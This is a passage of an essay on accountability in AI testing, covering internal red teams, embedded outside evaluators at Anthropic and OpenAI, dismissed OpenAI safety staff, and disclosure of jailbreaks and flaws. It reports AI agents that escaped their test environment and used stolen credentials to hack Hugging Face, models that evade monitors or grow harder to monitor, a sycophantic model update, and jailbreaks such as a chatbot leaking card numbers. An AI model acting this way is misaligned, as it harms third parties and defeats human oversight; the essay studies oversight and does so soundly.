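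Politicians could reasonably expect NASA to deliver what it promised, and managers could reasonably expect staff to follow procedure. Expert judgement can lose out to such demands even when everyone is doing their job. Romzek and Dubnick also warned that the reforms after the accident continued the move away from professional accountability and could make NASA's problems worse. An AI company that adds another committee after a bad release could make the same mistake if its testers end up spending their time preparing papers for it.

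The comparison with GPT-4o holds in part. In both cases, some of the people who knew the product well had doubts, and the organisation had respectable reasons to go ahead. But OpenAI's account mentions no political demand or missed deadline. Evidence that users liked the product outweighed the testers' doubts.

NASA also had an established engineering tradition, even if it could be distracted from it. AI red teaming is new and has few settled standards. A rocket engineer can object that nobody has shown a part to be safe at a given temperature, while a tester who thinks a chatbot's personality is wrong has much less to cite in support.

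The largest difference from *Challenger* is that OpenAI could restore the old model within days. When a rollback is possible, it is tempting to release a model and see what happens. That may be reasonable if the worst outcome is an irritating chatbot, but a rollback does not undo what a user has already done on the model's advice. *Challenger* is a closer parallel for a model that could cause serious harm before anyone could withdraw it.

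### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a risk can raise it with more senior people or with people outside the company. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned how freely safety staff could talk to outsiders. In July, the company had revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment. The agents had then used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

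About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

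The link to METR comes from Korbak, who said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang said OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email.

In a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during an unprecedented investigation. They said Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to inspection, and that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They said Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and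 had told the executive within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. All three denied leaking a story to the press.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, said the company told him that his memo about security was a major reason for his dismissal. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, the immediate trigger was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive information, but OpenAI reportedly disagreed.

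The public evidence does not show who was right about the three dismissals. A developer has good reason to guard its secrets, and working on safety does not entitle anyone to disclose them. But if staff cannot tell what they may say to an outside investigator, the careful ones will say less, even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help both sides.

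The researchers addressed the letter to three bodies responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. A worried employee might turn to these internal forums, but a letter does not oblige them to investigate or reply. The researchers also complained that OpenAI had never asked them about a rumoured allegation concerning a board-level memo, so they could not respond to it. If that is true, they faced consequences without the debate that Bovens thinks should come first.

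Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that at the end of October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on a model until independent oversight existed. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but it lacks the force of a subpoena or a law protecting whistleblowers.

### What internal testing does well

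Internal testers can work on a model before anyone else has seen it. Some OpenAI staff noticed that the GPT-4o update felt wrong before its general release, when withholding it would have kept it from most users. Insiders can also examine how a model came to behave as it does. Korbak, for example, had investigated why some of OpenAI's models were becoming harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. Someone who can only type prompts might notice such a change but would struggle to trace its cause.

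Internal testers can also get a flaw fixed quickly. In several of the organisations that Ren and colleagues examined, the people who attacked a system also worked out how to repair it. One team divided the simulated attacks among its members each day, then reported where the problems were and how to fix them. The testers didn't have to negotiate a contract or persuade a stranger that the flaw was real. Working this closely with the defenders can also make internal testers predictable, so a company that gains speed this way gives up some independence.

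Internal testing also helps a company learn, because the people who discover what they missed can change the next test. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding checks for sycophancy to its launch process. It could do this within days, without waiting for a regulator to define sycophancy or a court to assign blame.

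## What rights do invited outside evaluators have?

A developer's managers can't fire an outside evaluator for publishing a harsh judgement of the company. But she sees only what the company agrees to show her, and she usually has to sign a contract first. The contract largely determines whether she can question the developer and judge its conduct, or only supply it with test results.

### What the contract decides

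Suppose the company behind the shop chatbot invites an outsider to check how well it protects payment data. If the contract covers only the model, she can show that the chatbot leaks card numbers but can't ask who connected it to the payment database. If the contract also gives her access to internal documents, she might find the red team's warning from six weeks before launch. If she can interview staff, she can ask the product manager why he didn't fix the flaw.

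Other contract terms determine what the evaluator can do with her findings. If she has editorial control, she decides what her report concludes. A right of redaction lets the developer remove passages, and a right of delay gives it time to fix the flaw before she publishes. If she depends on the developer's fees, she may soften a finding to keep the client. An escalation clause specifies whom she can approach if the product manager ignores her. The contract may also require the developer to reply to her recommendations. Without that requirement, the developer need not respond even to a damning report.

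OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outsiders who assessed models before release. The assessor, called a "Supplier" in the contracts, could publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved the text in writing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract.

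OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results. It also said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, both published reports after such reviews. Still, the publication clause did not limit OpenAI's reasons for withholding approval, so an assessor who signed it could not be sure of being allowed to share its findings with anyone but OpenAI.

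OpenAI sometimes replied to its assessors in public. When outsiders reviewed its methods for estimating the most harm someone could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. This is close to what Bovens means by giving an account, but OpenAI described it as part of one successful collaboration, not as something assessors could demand.

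Anthropic had a different arrangement with METR for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). METR was not paid. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and then approved the final text for the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. METR could withhold its approval, but readers see only the wording that both sides accepted.

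### The first embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access similar to an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that some risks depend on how a developer uses its models internally, which outsiders can't easily examine by prompting a finished product. An evaluator on site can also compare what managers tell her with what she observes.

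The first such assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* included the findings and also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, the four companies gave METR non-public information without requiring it to get their approval for the report. The published version omitted some supporting context, and METR did not mark every omission. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

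In the second assessment, METR investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The evaluators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six after it agreed to further visits. They asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved limited. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The published report explained these limits and how much the redactions mattered.

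### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle before they begin:

1. What can the evaluators examine? The paper concentrates on the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether the models behave as their developers intend.
2. How can they gather information? They might use the developer's systems, question its staff or read its records, and most assessments will need all three.
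3. How long does the assessment last? It can have a fixed length, continue until it meets agreed criteria, or be continuous.
4. When does it take place? The developer might decide case by case, or there might be a schedule, a list of events that trigger a review, or unannounced visits.
5. What terms govern it? These cover access rights, the handling of secrets, the evaluators' independence and their legal protection.
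6. What becomes public? The options range from nothing at all, through a bare statement that a review occurred or a summary, to a detailed report.
7. Where can evaluators take a serious concern? There may be no formal route, or they may be able to go to a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government.

A developer that controls the timing of evaluations can invite evaluators when it expects good results, which makes a favourable report less informative. If reviews follow a known schedule, staff can tidy up the documents beforehand. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents. They acknowledge that evaluators who spend years in the same office may grow too close to the people they assess. One solution is to have colleagues who don't work on site review the findings.

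*Frontier AI Auditing* similarly grades assessments into four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to remain reliable even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. Without such labels, a company could call both a short visit and a permanent team "embedded", and the public might trust them equally.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own report, stating which recommendations it would adopt, its plan for adopting them, and its reasons for rejecting any others. It would also have to report its progress.

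Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be formally responsible for the company's response when evaluators escalate concerns. Evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. As the practice matures, they could also send a largely unredacted report to a government body in exceptional cases where the company's own governance had failed. Charnock and colleagues concede that this last step may be hard to arrange while developers can decline to take part.

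The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had happened. This might persuade a nervous company to participate, but it would be most useful to a company with something to hide. The paper itself recommends guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements

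In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wrote, "We want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making," but said it could not publish everything relevant to safety. Evaluators would see the confidential material and publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the team equipment and a workspace.

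A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected further details from OpenAI and the assessors.

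| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and length | Six METR staff, under a promise of ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Apollo: whether models try to subvert control. METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire: models' internal workings during training |
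| Systems and documents | Internal tools, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, data and records. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides |
| Staff | Evaluators work in Anthropic's offices | Apollo: approved employees. It must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Payment | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company | Transluce: no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
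| Control of the report | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce: editorial control. Apollo: two public reports. Goodfire: publishes findings as the work proceeds |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays. Apollo: no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: no published results on internal-only models |
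| Escalation | METR's report on its March pilot described no formal route | Transluce: OpenAI's executives, then its Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |

Anthropic's arrangement gives one evaluator broad access, while OpenAI divided the work among four with narrower tasks. OpenAI's approach has some advantages, since Apollo and Transluce have different expertise and may notice different things. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. But a serious problem might fall outside all four assignments, and these agreements give no evaluator a general right to look for it. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

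Goodfire's role is the least like a forum's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but Goodfire is closer to a second-party tester than to a body that judges OpenAI.

Transluce's published terms cover access, staff, payment and disagreements in some detail, but they do not require OpenAI to respond to the findings. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This improves on the open letter that the three dismissed researchers sent the committee, because the committee will at least have the evidence. However, the committee still does not have to tell Transluce or the public what it concludes.

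### Was the access "employee-like"?

Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, critics were comparing it with what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None of them could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

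Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's, partly because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Less than two months later, Apollo signed an agreement accepting what it called "scoped rules of access", though it described the project as a pilot towards embedded evaluations.

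OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list and had a process for getting official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

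One reason to start small is that a messaging service contains personal information and business plans unrelated to safety, and a company that has never hosted evaluators may need to learn how to protect them. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, although they have not settled the details. But the lack of an industry standard is a weak answer to this complaint, because Altman had already supplied a standard by comparing evaluators to employees, and OpenAI knows what its employees can see. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, noting that nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment, which seems right on the published terms.

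The restrictions on talking to staff are especially important after the October dismissals, when the three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outsiders. A list of approved employees is a clear rule, but it also means that an engineer who isn't on the list can't properly discuss unwelcome information with Apollo until somebody at OpenAI knows they are talking.

Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But suppose the product manager at the chatbot company privately admits that the launch date mattered more than the leak. He is unlikely to have put that in writing, and his company has little reason to attest to it. Apollo can at least say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest and explain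 how that limited its conclusions.

### Redactions and unfavourable findings

The best evidence on how redaction works in practice comes from two METR reports dated November 5, 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

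Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If AI is already speeding up AI research, publishing a detailed explanation could help competitors speed up too, including less careful ones. Publication could also create a security risk, because a report explaining how an agent could evade a company's monitors might help someone make that happen. Developers also hold information that belongs to customers or other firms. If evaluators could publish all of this, companies would show them much less.

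However, the same reason suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't check how much of the redacted evidence was really dangerous to publish. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss more serious. An honest summary may be enough when evidence points clearly one way, but when experts who have seen it are still unsure what it means, readers have to rely heavily on the experts' judgement.

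METR could limit the damage from Anthropic's redactions because it had kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the conclusions depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table helps readers see where to be cautious and puts some pressure on Anthropic to justify its redactions, but it can't show whether METR was right.

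In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report too, yet the disagreement, which it might have preferred to leave out, appeared in bold at the top.

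This is somewhat reassuring. A redaction right need not lead to the suppression of bad news, and an evaluator with its own editorial control can publicly contradict its host. But almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a right to redact "any non-public information" relies heavily on the company's good faith. Amodei's September proposal was narrower. According to Charnock and colleagues, it would let a developer remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that was simply unfavourable. Apollo's agreement has a similar exception for unfavourable findings. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a great deal, and the exception doesn't stop a company from publishing a finding but removing the evidence behind it.

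An evaluator can also review a report's redactions. In March 2026, METR received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage. METR then assessed the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them (METR, 2026). This is a sensible compromise because the company can keep information secret while an outsider checks that it has a reason to.

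The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models is harder to defend. Its staff will examine at least one such model, but the agreement bars them from publishing any results about it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also internal models. If Transluce found something alarming in a model that OpenAI never released, the Safety and Security Committee would learn about it but the public would not. OpenAI has an ordinary interest in keeping unreleased products private, but a ban on publishing any results covers far more than product details.

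Delay is easier to justify than a veto, provided it has a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. If a chatbot is leaking card numbers and the company can fix it within days, nobody benefits from an evaluator announcing the leak before then. But a developer that can keep extending the delay effectively has a veto. Partly for this reason, Charnock and colleagues suggest a time-limited review.

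### Can evaluators be independent of their hosts?

Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent and to hold no equity in the company they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs and the use of equipment and workspace. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much funding, it can afford to turn down a developer's terms.

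Embedded evaluators can face conflicts of interest even when the developer doesn't pay them, because their work depends on being invited back. An organisation that has built its reputation on inside access might hesitate to publish something that would end that access. Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company, or come to like the people they work beside. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing conflicts, rotating staff, and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator can join the developer or a competitor. Banking regulators impose a similar wait on some examiners. Each measure has drawbacks when few people have the skills to do the work, and a ban on anyone with past connections to a developer would exclude too many of them.

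OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also reviews and approves the Transluce staff who will work on site, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Most companies would want to screen outsiders before giving them access to unreleased models, but this means OpenAI approves the people who are supposed to hold it to account. An evaluator known for asking awkward questions might worry about passing the screening.

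Charnock and colleagues propose a contractual safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue evaluators over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They also want agreements to preserve whistleblowing rights, so that an evaluator who has tried the agreed route without success can still go to the authorities.

The developer takes risks too. Courts can compel an evaluator to hand over records, and a company that admits evaluators may expose misconduct of the kind a more secretive rival keeps hidden. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could discourage companies from volunteering. That is a good reason to require all companies to accept evaluators, but not a good reason to let the willing ones control what the public learns.

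### How much accountability the agreements supply

These agreements come considerably closer to meeting Bovens's seven elements than ordinary red teaming does. They establish a definite relationship between the developer and an evaluator. The evaluator can examine the company's conduct, such as how it tests and monitors its models, and can question at least some of the people responsible. It can then publicly judge that conduct, as METR did when it disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold.

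The obligation to give an account is weaker. A signed contract binds a developer more firmly than a chief executive's promise, but only within its terms and for as long as it lasts. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more records. Transluce can then complain to the Safety and Security Committee and report the refusal publicly, but it can't order anyone to produce the records. The published terms also don't require OpenAI to justify its conduct in response to the final report, so the debate that Bovens places between information and judgement may never happen.

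Consequences depend almost entirely on other people. An evaluator can damage a developer's reputation, and an oversight committee with the full findings could delay a release if the company has given it that power. The evaluator can't fine the company or withdraw a model. The audit office Bovens describes can't punish anyone either, but a parliament can act on its findings. Evaluators at OpenAI report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the public, which sees a redacted version of the findings.

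The developer also decides whether there will be another assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI both invited evaluators after their chief executives had promised to, and either company could offer narrower terms next time or decline another assessment. A law such as Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party for an annual audit, removes part of that choice.

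## What happens to flaws found by independent researchers and the public?

People who have no contract with a developer also find flaws, sometimes by accident. Suppose a customer discovers that a shop's chatbot reveals a stranger's card number when she words her request as a refund form in Welsh. The company can't edit her report, as it might an invited evaluator's. But nobody has to show her documents or answer her questions, and she may have broken the terms of service if she repeated the request to confirm the flaw.

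### Finding someone to tell

The customer could write to the shop, the company that built the chatbot, the developer of the underlying model, or a coordinator such as CERT.

Even specialists struggle to choose where to report a flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about the reporting systems that OpenAI and Anthropic run, and knew even less about the coordinators. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Anthropic gives one address for jailbreaks in its bounty terms of May 2026 and another in a list of its voluntary commitments. It has a third route for jailbreaks that help with hacking, a programme for its Claude Fable 5 model on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports from outside researchers. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, there is often no way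 to report a jailbreak to a developer.

A customer who reports a leak might want to stay anonymous for fear of a ban, but only 3 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow it. Her screenshot of the leak could also cause trouble, because it contains somebody else's card number. Anthropic tells testers in its bounty programme to report any access to such data and not to keep it. If the evidence is sexual images of children, even possessing it may be a crime, and few reporting systems explain what to do.

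### How coordinated disclosure works

Software companies and security researchers have a customary procedure for such reports, called coordinated disclosure. It usually runs like this:

1. The finder writes down how to reproduce the flaw and reports it privately to the company that can fix it, or to a coordinator.
2. The company acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the flaw.
3. The company ranks the flaw by severity and works on a fix. The finder answers questions and keeps quiet.
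4. The two sides agree on a publication date. If the flaw affects other companies, somebody warns them as well.
5. The company releases the fix, and the finder or the company publishes an account of the flaw.

People who find flaws have bargaining power because they can publish them. Hackers who posted flaws on mailing lists in the 1990s gave companies no time to prepare. Coordinated disclosure gives companies a grace period, but if a company wastes that time, the flaw may become public before the company has a fix.

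### Why AI flaws fit the procedure badly

A conventional software bug usually appears whenever somebody follows the same steps, but the chatbot might leak a card number on only one attempt in ten. The company could try the customer's prompt five times, see nothing wrong and close the report. OpenAI (2026) pays outsiders for reporting certain flaws through its Safety Bug Bounty, but text that hijacks another person's AI agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes. It also excludes attacks that could do harm at scale. If an attacker plants text that works one time in ten where 10,000 agents will read it, about 1,000 of them will be hijacked.

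The same prompt may also work on several companies' models. The finder then has to report it to each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

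Some AI flaws have no clean fix, which is the hardest problem for the procedure. Researchers have known for more than a decade that slightly altered images can fool image classifiers, and Sinha and colleagues report little progress on preventing it. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that AI has no equivalent of the definitive patch that a user installs and forgets. Developers often change the software around the model instead, which can create new problems. For example, some add demographic terms to users' prompts so that an image generator won't draw every doctor as a white man. That technique caused the controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races.

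A finder who must wait for a fix that never comes can never publish. If she publishes anyway, attackers can use the flaw for as long as it exists. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timelines for such cases and borrow software security's distinction between a general class of weakness and a specific instance of it. For example, the company could block the Welsh refund form, and the customer could then publish an account of it, even though people will keep finding other ways to talk chatbots out of their instructions.

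Longer disclosure timelines seem sensible, but they also weaken the finder's position, and a company could call a flaw unfixable to keep it secret. It might be better to announce by a fixed date that the flaw exists, without publishing how to exploit it. Singh and colleagues found broad support among practitioners for disclosing risks that developers have not fully fixed.

Developers and outsiders have no shared measure of how serious a jailbreak is. AI Frontiers reported that an alleged jailbreak, limited to some hacking tasks, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks of this kind, partly so that developers and governments could discuss them in the same terms. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing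 tools, works on more kinds of task, needs less skill to turn into an attack, or is easier to obtain. Anthropic can raise the rating if no quick fix is available.

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating, since a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential may score zero for ease of discovery. This is reasonable as a measure of danger, but it also gives a company that scores its own flaws an argument for treating publication as part of the problem.

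### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, to deal with some of these difficulties. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security coordinators and universities. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on.

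The form therefore begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the user to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a user can fill in up to 30.

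FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The user can just download it, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model the user named. In the chatbot case, the customer could alert the model's developer, CERT and a public incident database without filling in a separate form for each. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

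So far, the form has been tested only for usability. During the consultation, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found. They complained about ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the team made changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge that putting information about unpatched flaws in one place could attract attackers, which is one reason for not storing it.

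Several organisations have committed to receiving FLARE-AI reports, but that doesn't oblige them to answer. Longpre and colleagues present the form as a way to coordinate between organisations, and it does not prepare submissions for particular regulators. It should help a finding reach somebody who can fix the flaw. If the company that could fix it does nothing, the customer who reported it is no better able to demand a reason, though other organisations will at least know what she reported.

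### What safe harbours cover

Singh and colleagues wrote that US law did not protect people who test AI models in good faith, and that breaking a company's terms of service could lead to a suspended account or a lawsuit. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) reported that researchers had studied seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. It added that companies often suspended researchers for reporting flaws.

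Protection for researchers has since improved. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour that companies can adopt for AI research. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report a researcher for good-faith testing, and grants her a limited exemption from any terms of service that would interfere with it. If somebody else sues her, the company will state on request that she was acting in good faith. Adopters can advertise the safe harbour with a banner on their HackerOne profile, according to CyberScoop.

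A company can make these promises only for its own systems. If the shop's chatbot runs on another firm's model, the shop's safe harbour does not protect the customer from action by that firm.

Anthropic's bounty terms are narrower. The company promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but it alone decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. The terms don't mention account suspensions, though losing access could be a more realistic threat than a lawsuit to someone who studies Claude for a living. Anthropic can change the policy at any time, but reports made before a change remain under the old terms.

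### What bounties pay for

Members of the public are most likely to find jailbreaks, which the main public bounties exclude. OpenAI's safety bounty covers hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them. Anthropic's general bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It is understandable that neither company wants to pay for every prompt that produces minor misbehavior, such as swearing.

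The most dangerous jailbreaks go to private programmes. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To win it, a tester must find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a whole set of biological safety questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Few people would want such a jailbreak to circulate freely, but a researcher who signs has moved from third-party to second-party testing. Depending on its wording, the agreement may also stop her from telling the public how OpenAI responded.

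Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its general bounty within three business days and to make its best efforts to keep researchers informed. It then decides, at its "sole discretion", whether a vulnerability exists. Researchers must not tell the public or any third party about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, and it lets them report similar flaws to other companies. But the terms set no date after which researchers can publish without its confirmation, so they lack the deadline that makes coordinated disclosure effective.

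Such terms nearly reverse the roles Bovens describes. The finder explains and justifies what she did, while the company questions her, judges her conduct and decides whether she deserves a reward or has lost her protection.

### What testers and hosts owe each other

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI testers and the companies they test should hold each other to account, as they do in computer security, where the two sides agree on rules of engagement before a test begins. The company sets the scope, protects good-faith testers from legal action, allows them to publish after a grace period and keeps them informed about disclosure. The testers stay within the agreed limits, demonstrate each flaw and describe its risk fairly. Sinha and colleagues say that leading AI developers often fail to protect good-faith research, and that researchers often skip responsible disclosure or test for attacks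 that no real adversary would attempt.

A duty to allow publication after a grace period would fill the gap in Anthropic's terms. But rules of engagement suit people who have agreed to work together. The customer who stumbled on the refund form never negotiated a scope and has only whatever policy the company posted. The tester and host also owe these duties only to each other, so both could fulfill them without telling the people whose card numbers leaked.

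### The public at DEF CON

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading AI developers would submit their models to public testing at the DEF CON conference that August. AI Village, a DEF CON community, organised the event with two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. Over two and a half days, college students, community advocates, security professionals and policymakers competed for points by making models from eight developers misbehave. Federal science officials and the Congressional AI Caucus were also involved.

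In 2024 the organisers published a report and a dataset of conversations that had elicited harmful content. The dataset became the basis for a bounty programme on bias. Outsiders could study how the models had failed, which was more than most company exercises allowed at the time. The conversations alone don't show what any developer did about the failures.

Some of these developers had made promises that summer in a voluntary agreement between the White House and seven leading AI companies, not all of which were at DEF CON. Red teaming was the first accountability measure mentioned in the agreement. But the promises were made to the government, so a player who got a model to reveal a hidden card number could not invoke them. In *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) welcomed the event as a way to involve more people, but argued that red teaming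 could support accountability only if laws and enforcement backed it.

DEF CON illustrates Bovens's doubts about holding anyone to account before the public at large. The players dispersed afterwards, and no organisation represented them. A developer that wanted to justify its decisions to them would have had no obvious body to address, and nobody could have asked follow-up questions for them. If most of the players had concluded that one company was reckless, they would have had no procedure for saying so together and no penalty to impose. They could have complained to journalists or stopped using the product, as anyone can.

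### Taking part without a right to an answer

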